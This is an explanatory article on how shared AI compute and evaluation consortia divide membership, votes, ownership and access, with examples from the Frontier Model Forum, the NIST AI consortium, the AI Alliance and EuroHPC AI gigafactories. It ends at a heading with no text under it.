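# Membership, ownership limits and access rights in shared AI compute and evaluation consortia

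## What do these consortia share, and what does it mean to control one?

AI research depends on large computing centres and on teams skilled at testing what models can do, and few organisations can maintain either alone. Companies, universities and governments increasingly pool both in consortia. A consortium here means any arrangement in which several organisations jointly fund, govern or use a facility or service, whatever its legal form. Some consortia run machines, as the European Union's shared supercomputer programme does. Others test models or write standards for them, as would a body that OpenAI is planning with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The founders of a consortium have to settle who may join, who votes, who owns the assets and who may use them. These decisions do much to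 determine whether it works for all its members or mainly for the largest.

### Compute and evaluation

*Compute* is short for computational resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes in the term the chips, software and data centres that developers need to build and run AI systems. Consortium members divide up machine time, meaning hours on a given number of chips. An *evaluation* is a systematic assessment of a model's performance, abilities, weaknesses or likely effects, before or after release. It may use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a score. An audit, by contrast, is a formal check that an organisation or system complies with a standard.

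A *frontier developer* is a company that builds models at or near the highest current level of ability. The boundary is vague, and legislators tend to draw it by scale. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, the law targets developers of the most powerful and expensive models, who use an extraordinary amount of compute. So the companies that use the most compute are also the ones whose models most need testing, and compute and evaluation consortia have to deal with the same few firms.

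Cost is the most obvious reason to share compute. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a survey of ways to hold AI resources in common, points out that only a handful of firms and states have clusters of the specialised chips that frontier models require. A university without such a cluster has to use someone else's, which may influence its research. One expert told Wei, Ezell and colleagues, for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), that this can favour research useful to whoever owns the infrastructure over purely exploratory work. One response is to create a public pool of compute. California's law set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud platform for AI research, according to the California Legislature's summary.

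For evaluation, the scarcer resource is often skilled people. Governments have limited expertise in advanced AI and limited knowledge of what happens inside the companies. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026), by Li Jia (李佳), reports that some of those planning the industry body think even the US government's own testing centre may have too few resources for the increasingly complex tests that frontier models need. A common tester also makes results comparable, which they are not if every developer chooses its own tasks, prompts and number of attempts. But even comparable results have limits, because of what Bengio and colleagues call an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

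Companies that test their own models also face distrust. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues complained that companies publicise favourable examples of responsible use and withhold less convenient information. One cited GPT-4, about which OpenAI disclosed less than it had about earlier models and less than was customary in the industry at the time. An insurer or ministry that relies on a test result would rather get it from a tester with less to lose from a bad result.

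Sharing machine time has different effects from sharing test results. In the theory of the commons, which grew out of studies of fisheries, pastures and irrigation, a resource is *subtractable* if one person's use leaves less for others. Machine time is subtractable because an hour that goes to one member's training run is an hour that no other member gets. Garrido-Merchán accordingly treats frontier compute as highly rival and knowledge as hardly rival at all. Access to a cluster is easier to restrict than access to a fishing ground, because the operator can shut a user out by closing an account. Members of a compute consortium can also measure how the machine time is divided. If one of them takes 40 per cent of the hours, the log records it, and the quality of work done in the other 60 per cent is unaffected.

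By contrast, any number of people can read a test result without using it up, but it can lose its meaning. If benchmark questions get into a model's training data, its score rises without a matching gain in ability, a problem that Bengio and colleagues list as data contamination. A tested company, however small its stake in the testing body, can also spoil a result for everyone who relies on it by influencing which version of the model the testers receive, which dangers they look for, or whether a bad result is published.

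### Four separate rights

A consortium's founding document, such as a charter, statutes or a shareholders' agreement, allocates four distinct things. *Membership* is formal standing. A member receives notices, attends meetings, accepts the rules and usually pays dues. *Votes* decide questions that come before the members or the board. *Ownership* is a stake in the capital, with a claim on the assets if the consortium winds up. *Access* is an enforceable right to use the facility, test a model or see results on stated terms. These are easy to confuse because buying shares in an ordinary company usually brings membership, votes and ownership together.

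An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose a group of organisations builds a $100 million computing cluster called Tarn and agrees on the following terms.

| Party | Member? | Share of capital | Votes (of 10) | Machine time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | yes | 60% | 4 | 30% |
| University | yes | 25% | 3 | 40% |
| State research agency | yes | 15% | 2 | none |
| Patients' association | yes | none | 1 | none |
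| Chip supplier | yes | none | none | none |
| Start-up | no | none | none | 30%, by contract |

The developer paid for more than half of Tarn but cannot pass a motion alone. The patients' association has a vote but invested nothing. The start-up gets nearly a third of the machine time but has no say in how Tarn is run and no right to be told when the board meets. The agency owns part of a cluster it never uses, and the chip supplier has bare membership, which lets it attend meetings and read the papers. Members can have good reasons to accept such terms. The developer may accept four votes because it wants the university's researchers and the agency's money, and a start-up short of cash may well prefer paying a usage fee to contributing capital.

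A rule that limits the developer to four votes, whatever it owns, is a *voting cap*. A rule that barred it from holding more than, say, 40 per cent of the capital would be an *ownership cap*. Both depend on knowing who counts as one party. For this purpose, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a person's affiliates as those who control that person, are controlled by that person, or share a controller with that person, directly or through intermediaries. Without such a clause, Tarn's developer could have a subsidiary buy out the agency and take its seat, which would give the developer control of six votes out of ten.

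### Residual control and legal form

After three years, Tarn replaces half its chips with much faster ones. The start-up's contract entitles it to 30 per cent of the machine time, but does not specify whether that includes time on the new chips or only 30 per cent of what was there when the parties signed. *Residual control* is the power to decide whatever the contracts and rules leave open, and it normally belongs to the owner. In Tarn it belongs to the board, because the founders attached decisions to the ten votes and not to the capital.

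Such gaps are unavoidable because no contract can cover every contingency, and a fast-moving technology creates more of them. A power shortage may force the operator to turn some users away. Evaluators in a testing body may find a danger that the reporting rules don't cover, and someone must decide whether to publish it, report it to a government or tell only the developer. An access right protects its holder well in situations the parties foresaw, but much less well in others. It also depends on whoever operates the system. Garrido-Merchán, drawing on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument that technical architecture is itself a form of regulation, counts interfaces and access restrictions among the instruments of governance. At Tarn, the engineer who sets job-queue priorities could severely slow the start-up's work without any vote.

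Who holds this power depends first on the consortium's legal form. A contractual consortium creates no new legal person. Its members sign an agreement, keep title to what each brings in, and generally need one another's consent for anything the agreement omits. A non-profit membership corporation has members instead of shareholders and may not distribute its surplus to them. A board, usually elected by the members, decides whatever the rules leave open. In a cooperative, the users own the business and generally have one vote each, however much they buy or invest. A company belongs to its shareholders, who vote in proportion to their shares unless its articles provide otherwise. A public joint undertaking is a body under EU law through which the Union, participating states and often industry pool money for a common programme. A treaty organisation has states as its members, so a company can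 take part only as a supplier, adviser or user.

Tarn looks most like a company with unusual voting articles; if it were a non-profit corporation, it would have no shares to divide. Founders can adjust most of these legal forms considerably, so the label is a poor guide to who is in control. For a more revealing test, Garrido-Merchán borrows from the political economist Elinor Ostrom and asks whether most of those affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Owners set the rules in a firm, statute sets them under a regulator, and users help set them in a true commons. By this test, Tarn is a commons for its university but an ordinary supplier to its start-up.

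### Capture

*Capture* is the steering of a shared body by one member, or one class of members, toward their own interests and against its stated purpose. The idea comes from research on government regulation. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), defines it broadly as the whole process by which special interests affect state intervention. Wei and colleagues define it more strictly, requiring both an outcome against the public interest and industry influence that caused it. Suppose a developer's engineer persuades a testing consortium to repair a faulty test. This is capture under the broad definition but not the strict one, because the repair doesn't harm the public interest. The strict definition suits consortia better, because organisations join them to have some influence.

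It does require a purpose to judge the outcome against. Agreeing on one is hard in public policy: the experts in Wei and colleagues' study named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only the prevention of harm had wide support, in 15 of 17 interviews. A consortium's founders can make this easier by writing down a specific one. For example, a duty to publish every test result within 90 days is more useful than a duty to "advance safe AI", which the consortium could use to justify almost any decision.

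Capture can also make rules either stricter or weaker. In the economist George Stigler's classic account, established firms support strict rules that keep newcomers out. Most of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study worried instead about weak regulation or none, and only three discussed the use of policy to hold back competitors. In a consortium, membership fees that only the largest firms can pay would keep newcomers out, and tests so easy that every model passes would have the same effect as weak regulation.

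Two studies have looked systematically at capture in AI, and both concern public policy, not consortia. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with policy experts from government, universities and civil society, most of them in the United States. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management, meaning the selective release or withholding of facts, in 9. The sample was small and not random, and the table probably affected the answers, so the counts are better read as a ranking of the experts' concerns than as a measure of how often each kind of influence occurs. Most of the experts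 did not regard US AI policy as captured, and none suggested that companies were then pursuing capture through governance structures, meaning the design of the institutions themselves. This is only modestly reassuring for a consortium, because its largest members may well have helped to write the founding document.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) includes "standard setting in consortia" in its taxonomy of 27 mechanisms, which range from lobbying and the revolving door to "ethics washing". The term describes companies using a friendly consortium to fix standards or practices without the other parties concerned. Seven experts drew up the taxonomy in weekly meetings over ten months. The team then applied it to 100 news articles and found 249 instances. Of these articles, 25 came from a collection researchers had shared in a private forum, and 75 were Reuters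 stories from the periods around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. Two annotators read each article separately. Their labels agreed exactly for 21 articles, overlapped for 44 and had nothing in common for 35, and they settled their differences by discussion. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles, with lobbying appearing in 40 per cent of the forum articles and 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. The study is therefore weak evidence of how common each mechanism is, and the taxonomy is more useful here than the numbers. The team does not claim to have measured the extent of capture.

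A company has to lobby a ministry from outside, but as a member of a consortium it can exert influence from inside and may have a vote. Five routes of influence matter most in a consortium.

Money is the most visible means of control. A member that pays most of the dues or lends the machines may influence the staff without asking for anything, because they know their salaries depend on its renewal. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that industry doesn't have to change anyone's mind, because it can fund people who sincerely share its views. Board seats give more direct control. Two of the European experts in the same study thought that larger corporations may have more control over what trade associations decide, and another worried that standards bodies have too many industry representatives.

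Voting rules do much less to limit control of the agenda, which takes effect before anybody votes. Whoever drafts the test plan decides which dangers the testers will look for, and in a technical field the drafter is often the member with the most engineers. The former staffer likened arguing with companies over technical detail to arguing with the military about its own statistics, where the side that produces the figures has the advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* lists this information imbalance, rapid innovation and concentrated resources among the reasons AI is especially prone to capture.

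A large member can influence decisions without a vote by threatening to leave. Tarn's developer has only four votes, but if it is allowed to withdraw its 60 per cent of the capital, the other members will hesitate to outvote it. Birhane and colleagues classify comparable pressure on governments as "economic coercion", a category they eventually limited to explicit threats. That limit makes labelling cleaner, but in a small consortium where everyone knows the accounts, the threat hardly needs to be stated.

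The remaining way to control a consortium is to control the data or models it depends on, which matters most for evaluation bodies. Testers can examine only what a developer lets them run. One of Wei and colleagues' experts spoke of "stonewalling or slow-walking" in response to official inquiries, and a testing consortium without a firm access right could face the same. Even without a seat on the board, a developer that dislikes a planned test can supply an older version of the model, limit the testers' hours on it, or delay their access until after the release.

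## Who may join, and who votes, in today's AI evaluation consortia?

Evaluation bodies have a strong reason to admit AI developers, because they depend on developers for access to unreleased models. They differ over who else may join and what members may decide. The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, is an industry non-profit that works on the safety and security of the most advanced models. The NIST AI Consortium brings together outside organisations to develop ways of measuring and testing AI under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. The AI Alliance supports openly licensed software, data and models, including tools for testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* and the AI Alliance's summary of its governance describe quite different terms.

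| | Frontier Model Forum | NIST AI Consortium | AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Firms that can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, and that meet safety conditions | Organisations with expertise, products, data or models to contribute, after screening by NIST | Organisations that commit to be an "anchor sponsor" of a major part of the programme |
| What members provide | Fees, for at least three years; amount not stated | Expertise, models, data, infrastructure or meeting space | Money, staff, computers, data or services; no set fee stated |
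| Who decides | A board of members' representatives | NIST | Two boards, a steering committee and the leaders of each project |
| Members' votes | Not stated | None described | Not stated |
| How board seats are filled | From member firms; method not stated | No members' board described | Not stated |
| What non-members get | Issue briefs and progress updates | NIST's public announcements | Nearly all finished work, under open licences, and the chance to contribute |

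Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* explains that member firms fund the organisation through fees and that their representatives oversee it. It does not explain whether a firm that pays more has more votes, so it is unclear from these pages whether the Forum's six members have equal voting power.

### Admission by capability

The Forum's main entry test is technical. For membership purposes, a general-purpose model counts as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk abilities. If the best model from a year ago scores 60 on such a benchmark and the best current one scores 90, a newcomer whose model scores 65 qualifies. The Forum chose this definition to include more firms than the few with the very best models, but the required performance keeps rising as newer models complete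 their year in use.

Applicants must also publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and show that their internal reviews can delay or suspend a release. They must support safety research, including evaluations by third parties. These conditions give a firm some reason to improve its practices before it applies. They also give existing members a publicly acceptable reason to reject a competitor, although competition law may limit how far they can use it. In June 2025 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

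A small membership makes it easier to share secrets. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's member firms agreed to exchange information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. One such flaw is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Attackers can use a jailbreak as readily as developers can, so there is a good case for circulating the details only among firms that can repair their models. But this makes it harder for outside testers to check whether a repair worked. A university laboratory, for example, can read the Forum's public briefs, but the agreement gives it no right to the reports behind them.

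The capability test also determines whose interests the board represents. Every member builds frontier models or deploys them at scale, so an evaluation that delayed releases across the industry would cost all of them money. Independent testers, universities and consumer groups cannot join, however skilled they are. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum said a global advisory board of leaders from across the field would inform its work. By September 2026 its mission page no longer mentioned one. An advisory board could not have outvoted the members, but it would have given outsiders a regular chance to be heard.

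### Admission by payment

Many industry bodies sell membership in tiers, and the top tier often includes a board seat. Suppose five companies each pay $500,000 a year and appoint one director each, while 100 smaller organisations each pay $10,000 and together elect two directors. The five companies provide about 71 per cent of the fees and hold the same share of the board's votes, although they make up less than 5 per cent of the members. Whether that is fair depends on what the body does. Votes in proportion to fees may be reasonable if it mainly builds software that the large companies will use, but if it tests those companies' models, the same rule lets them choose the tests.

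Membership tiers already exist in AI standards work. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), a Linux Foundation body that promotes open protocols for AI agents, announced 18 new Gold members and 79 new Silver members in February 2026, bringing its total to 146. Its new board chair, David Nalley, is a director at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The foundation presents his appointment as part of "strong, neutral governance". A chair from a large cloud company may well act neutrally, but members who doubt it need conflict-of-interest rules that they can check.

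The AI Alliance defines a member as an organisation that has committed to be an anchor sponsor of a major component of its programme. It counts staff, computers and data as sponsorship as well as money, so a university with many good programmers but little cash could qualify. The Alliance consists of two linked non-profits, a charity for research and education and a trade association that may lobby and set commercial standards. Each has its own board, which controls finance and legal matters. A steering committee advises on strategy across both, and project leaders make the daily decisions.

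Formal control matters less in the Alliance than in a testing service, because anyone can contribute to its projects and use what they produce. Contributors keep ownership of their work and license it to everybody. The Alliance generally releases code and trained model parameters under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others copy and change them. If the boards took a shared testing tool in a direction its users disliked, those users could continue with their own copy. This protection is much weaker for tests that only work if they stay secret. The Alliance bars confidential information from its projects, and a model's developer can train on any question the Alliance publishes. A test of whether a model will help with biological weapons, for example, would be a poor fit for such a body.

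### Admission by contribution

Organisations apply to join NIST's consortium with a letter of interest, which must describe their role, their expertise and the products, data or other technical capabilities they would use. Foreign organisations may apply, but individuals cannot join in their own name. NIST screens applicants and asks those it accepts to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research between a federal agency and an outside party. The agreement must name everyone who will take part, even informally.

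Organisations that could never train a frontier model can join. According to MeriTalk, the members include state and local governments, non-profits and large technology companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. But relying on contribution still favours members with many engineers to spare.

NIST also selects applicants who submit complete letters on a first come, first served basis. When places or staff time are short, this favours organisations that follow government notices and have lawyers ready to read the contract. According to its application page, NIST expects to review new letters about twice a year. The page describes no reserved places for civil society, universities or small firms. In November 2025, NIST was not accepting new letters.

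### The NIST consortium: many members, few decisions

The NIST AI consortium began work in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, alongside a government institute for AI safety. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that it had about 200 members at launch and about 280 by 2026. On 29 May 2026, NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the name and changed the scope to AI measurement, innovation and adoption. The new aims include promoting the use of AI developed in the United States.

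Some of the earlier work continues. One of six task groups deals with evaluation methods, and another restarts the original consortium's group on chemical and biological security. Three others cover risk assessment, the weaknesses of generative AI, and standard templates for documenting models and data. The remaining group writes "zero drafts", preliminary versions of standards that NIST then submits to the private bodies that adopt them.

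The members did not choose the new purpose, which FedScoop traces to a recommendation in the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST required them to sign a contract amendment accepting the changes. An organisation that had joined to work on safety could sign or give up its place, and members could not block the change, however many objected. By late October 2026, NIST had changed the wording again, describing the aim on its application page as promoting "the development of super intelligence" and asking for experts in subjects such as "Super Intelligence Metrology" (metrology is the science of measurement).

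Outsiders also cannot easily find out what the members have achieved. NIST had promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", but FedScoop found that the agency had not publicly shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST gives the complete list of activities only to members. Members may describe their participation only in a short text that NIST has written, and they must send NIST any opinion article for clearance before publication. The fixed text includes a statement that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products through the consortium. This is reasonable, because a company could otherwise advertise membership as a seal of approval. But the rule goes further than necessary, because it also makes it difficult for a member to tell the public that a task group is going badly.

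A large membership without decision rights can still be useful. It gives the agency access to expertise it lacks and lets hundreds of organisations learn the same methods and terms. A large company also cannot buy or assemble a majority, since members have no votes. But influence then rests with the members who write the zero drafts and with the government, which can change the consortium's purpose by itself. With so few public records, an outsider cannot tell whether the 280 members have influenced NIST's methods or mainly made them look more credible.

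Important tests may also come from outside the consortia. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale developed it under a two-party agreement with NIST's testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a possible dual use. A small partnership like this can work quickly and keep its questions secret, but it can also give one company more influence over a government test than a consortium member has through a task group.

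### The 2023 proposal to join developers and testers

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a consortium whose members would be AI developers and third-party evaluators. The consortium would cover risks to nations or large social systems, such as supply chains and financial markets. It would decide which evaluations were most urgent, delegate them to evaluators, accredit those evaluators and develop standards from the results.

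One argument for an intermediary is that it would simplify coordination. If six developers, ten testers and 20 regulators each dealt directly with everyone in the other two groups, they would need 380 relationships. With one intermediary they would need 36. An intermediary could also divide the work more sensibly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that half of all evaluators might end up studying deception by AI systems while none studied, say, the concentration of power. Some duplication is valuable in a young science because a second team can check the first team's result, but somebody has to decide where it is worth paying for.

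Conflicts of interest are the harder problem. Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed six outside organisations that were evaluating frontier models in September 2023. They judged that only one, the RAND Corporation, had a strong record of objective research, and that the others had strong ties to the laboratories whose systems they tested. Such ties are hard to avoid when few people have the necessary skills and most of them know each other. One contributor to their own proposal worked at Apollo Research, one of the six.

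Paid testing can weaken evaluation even if nobody is dishonest. Suppose a law requires an accredited evaluation before each release, and developers choose and pay the evaluator. An evaluator with lower standards causes fewer delays and provides the same certificate, so it attracts more customers. Stricter competitors then have to relax their standards or lose business. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe two ways this decline reinforces itself. When evaluators find few problems, investment in better methods looks unnecessary, so they become less able to find any. Everyone also gets used to clean results, which makes a bad one socially and commercially harder to report.

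The proposal combines a wider range of evaluators with central coordination. Evaluators from different countries and backgrounds are less likely to share blind spots or friends at a laboratory. But variety alone would give developers more chances to find a lenient evaluator. If the consortium assigned the work, developers could no longer choose who tested them. This would weaken the commercial tie considerably, but a conflict of interest would remain because developers would also be members of the consortium. If they could outvote the evaluators on accreditation or the choice of tests, they would collectively regain much of the influence each had given up, so the proposal's success would depend heavily on its voting rules.

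Parts of the design now exist in separate bodies. The Frontier Model Forum connects developers with one another but does not admit independent evaluators as such. The NIST consortium has a much broader membership, but it works on measurement methods and does not evaluate commercial products. Neither assigns independent testers to particular models. The industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning might come closer. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the US government has an accord with six frontier developers and may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry.

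### Who should design the tests?

All these entry rules affect who decides what a good AI system is. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies gain political power when they design the evaluations on which governments rely. In their account, a formal standard is legitimate because it is technical, rests on consensus among experts in the subject, and usually has the approval of a recognised body. An AI evaluation may be technical but lack the consensus and approval. Yet companies and officials often talk about evaluations as if they were standards, which gives them authority they have not earned through a comparable process.

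Authority moves in steps from regulators to evaluations, and from specialists in civil rights, privacy or consumer protection to specialists in AI. A company starts with a social concern, such as fairness or child safety, and picks a set of questions and a score to represent it. People use the score to rank models, and the ranking looks objective because it is numerical. By the time a policymaker cites it, the disputed choices about what fairness means and whose complaints count are no longer visible. Abdu and Jacobs add that the same result can serve as advertising, as a tool of governance and as evidence for or against regulation. They cite headlines about GPT-4 passing the bar exam, a test that measures something quite different from the ability to practise law.

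This argument is about language and institutions, and it does not measure how much power has moved. It is most convincing for tests of social harms, where choosing what to measure is itself a political decision. It is less convincing for narrower questions, such as whether a model can find a known flaw in software. People with very different politics can usually agree on what counts as success in such a test, although they may disagree about which result should stop a release.

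Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, start from the same conflict of interest but view private standards more favourably. They accept that the people with the deepest technical knowledge often have interests that differ from the public's. But those best placed to represent the public tend to lack the technical fluency to write effective measures. Because no available arrangement fully provides both expertise and public representation, they compare private standards with government regulation as it exists rather than with an ideal regulator. They regard capture by industry as a real danger that good institutional design can reduce.

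Excluding companies from a consortium may not keep them from setting standards. Mueller and Yoo point out that a single firm's technology can become a standard because everyone uses it, as happened for a time with CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips. A developer outside a consortium could likewise publish a benchmark that the whole industry adopts. As a member, it would at least have to defend its choices to the other members, provided that some of them were not developers. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises core internet protocols, goes furthest towards open entry. It has no formal membership requirement, and anyone may join its mailing lists and meetings. Open entry removes the power to exclude, but organisations with large staffs still have an advantage.

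Testers' lack of expertise is probably easier to solve than their lack of access to models. For DualChem, experts selected the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, which suggests that testers can recruit people who know the subject without letting developers define it. In 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that OpenAI's access programme for researchers had an opaque admission process and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no such programme, so evaluators with personal connections had an advantage. Any tester can pay to use a model that is on sale, but even a well-qualified tester needs the developer's consent or an enforceable right of access to examine a model before its release or with its safeguards switched off.

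## How do shared computing facilities divide ownership and machine time?

Machine time, unlike access to an unreleased model, is easy to count, so many computing consortia start by giving each party time in proportion to what it paid. The clearest example is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which buys supercomputers with EU and national money. All its operational machines are in the TOP500 list of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and JUPITER is in the top ten, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

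### Members and votes in the European joint undertaking

The joint undertaking's founding law is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021). The members are the Union (represented by the European Commission), participating states and private organisations. The regulation names all 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway, and lets four more countries join if they take part in a relevant EU funding programme. It also names two private members, both associations of companies and research bodies: ETP4HPC for supercomputing and DAIRO for data, AI and robotics. Other organisations established in the EU may apply to join if they support research there and contribute money or work. No member may transfer its membership without the Governing Board's consent.

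Private members must together contribute at least €900 million, directly or through their own members. They have no votes, but their chairs may attend board meetings and speak. They also have some influence over the research programme, because they appoint up to six of the twelve members of an advisory group that helps draft it.

The Union holds half of the board's votes and must cast them as a block. The states divide the other half differently depending on the decision. For general administration, which includes the conditions for using the Union's machine time, each state has an equal vote. For plans to buy machines and the choice of hosts, the Union needs the support of 55 per cent of the participating EU countries, representing 65 per cent of their population. For tenders, and for the later sale or transfer of a machine, the states vote in proportion to what each contributed to it, and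 a proposal needs 75 per cent of all votes.

The Union has a veto under each of these rules. The last rule also gives a veto to any state that pays more than half of the states' contribution to a machine, because a decision needs 25 per cent of the vote from the states in addition to the Union's 50 per cent. The board is also responsible for any task that the statutes do not give to another body, so governments keep residual control.

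### Who owns the machines and who gets the hours

Ownership depends on the type of machine. The table includes AI gigafactories, which the Council added in January 2026.

| Facility | Union pays up to | Who pays the rest | Who owns it | Union's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end supercomputer | 50% of purchase and running costs | Host state or states | The joint undertaking | In proportion to payment, at most 50% |
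| Mid-range supercomputer | 35% of purchase and running costs | Host state or states | The joint undertaking and the states together | In proportion to payment, at most 35% |
| Industrial-grade supercomputer | 35% of purchase cost | Private partners | The joint undertaking, alone or with the partners | In proportion to payment, at most 35% |
| AI gigafactory | 17% of the cost of computing equipment | States, which must at least match the Union, and a consortium | The joint undertaking owns the part the Union paid for, or nothing if the Union buys time instead | In proportion to payment |

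The joint undertaking owns all of a high-end machine, but the Union gets at most half of the machine's time. The rest goes to the host states, which divide it among themselves. A hosting entity, which must be established in an EU country, runs the machine under contract. After at least five years, the board may transfer the machine to the hosting entity, which must pay its remaining value.

The Council of the European Union also limited how the hours can be used. Public-sector users pay nothing for the Union's share of the time, and small firms may get free time for their own innovation. Larger companies get free time for EU-funded research but pay market prices for commercial work, which may take up no more than 20 per cent of the Union's hours. On a machine where the Union has half the time, that is 10 per cent of the total. The limit does not apply to the host states' half, but the regulation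 reserves every machine except the industrial-grade ones "primarily" for publicly funded research, public services and innovation by small firms. A state could probably sell some of its hours, but not most of them, to a large AI developer without breaking that rule.

### What public money buys in a gigafactory

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) added "AI factories" to the joint undertaking's work, mainly to help start-ups. These are supercomputing centres with chips suited to AI, and the most advanced can be used mainly to develop mid-sized models. Gigafactories are meant for the largest models. According to *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the next generation of frontier models is expected to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories have.

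Private money is to pay for most of each AI gigafactory. A consortium of companies, possibly with public partners, builds and runs it and pays all the running costs. The European Union can either pay for up to 17 per cent of the computing equipment, in which case EuroHPC JU owns that part for at least five years, or promise to buy machine time of the same value and own nothing. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the public parties will buy time from the winners of the current competition. The consortia will therefore own the machines, and the governments will be large customers with some special rights.

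The special rights take the form of a public governance body for each gigafactory, on which the Commission and the paying states sit. The consortium needs this body's approval before it gives foreign organisations access in ways that might harm the Union's security or autonomy, makes major changes to ownership, control or finances, or significantly changes the facility's purpose. The regulation otherwise leaves management to the consortium. If the contracts do not cover who may use new chips first, the private owners will probably decide. On an ordinary EuroHPC supercomputer, the public board would more likely decide.

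Under the plan described in The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, up to four medium-sized projects can each receive €100 million of EU money in a first phase and €400 million in a second. Up to three larger projects can each receive twice as much. If all seven go ahead, the EU pays €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. Only the first phase has firm funding, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, because the second depends on an EU budget for 2028 to 2034 that governments have not yet agreed. A consortium that builds for both phases takes a considerable risk, because four-fifths of its EU funding is not yet secured.

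No gigafactory exists yet. The Commission had received no bids by 22 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026), though bidders for large contracts usually wait until the deadline. The deadlines have also moved. Bids for medium-sized projects are due by 4 February 2027. The organisers extended the deadline for large projects from 3 to 30 December 2026, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, told Diário de Notícias that member states had asked for more time to arrange their financing. She added that an earlier call for expressions of interest had drawn 77 projects, when the Commission had expected four or five. Industry experts cited by Fakti were more worried about demand, because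 few companies want to rent machines to train their own models.

### A worked example

Imagine a gigafactory with 20,000 AI chips whose computing equipment costs €1 billion. The Union pays €170 million, the host state €230 million and a private consortium €600 million. Running without a break, the chips provide 20,000 × 8,760 = 175.2 million chip-hours a year. The regulation makes each public funder's time directly proportional to its payment, so

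hours for a funder = total hours × (its payment ÷ cost of the computing equipment).

The consortium keeps what is left.

| Party | Payment | Chip-hours a year | Votes on the joint undertaking's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | €170m (17%) | 29.8 million | 50% |
| Host state | €230m (23%) | 40.3 million | 50% |
| Private consortium | €600m (60%) | 105.1 million | none |

Board decisions about the gigafactory's public governance body need 75 per cent of the votes, so the Union and the state must agree, although the state paid more. The consortium has no vote on the board, but it runs the facility and controls 60 per cent of the machine time.

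The result changes if two states share the €230 million, with one paying €150 million and the other €80 million. They split the states' half of the votes in proportion, so they hold about 32.6 and 17.4 per cent of the total. The Union and the larger payer together have 82.6 per cent, which is enough to decide, but the Union and the smaller payer have only 67.4 per cent and cannot decide without the larger one. The smaller state's vote can therefore never change the outcome, though the state still gets 14 million chip-hours a year.

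The choice of which costs count as contributions matters as much as the percentages. The formula counts only computing equipment. If the land, buildings and power supply cost another €500 million, the consortium pays €1.1 billion of the €1.5 billion capital cost, or 73 per cent, but still gets 60 per cent of the time. It also pays for electricity and staff. The public funders get the other 40 per cent of the time for 27 per cent of the capital. This is good for public users but may help explain why companies hesitate to bid. The calculation for an ordinary high-end supercomputer does include running costs.

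The table assumes that the public funders pay for equipment. If they buy time instead, as in the current competition, the regulation ties their hours to the size of the purchase. It doesn't set an hourly price, so a government that agrees to a higher price gets fewer hours for the same money.

### Limits on foreign and dominant owners

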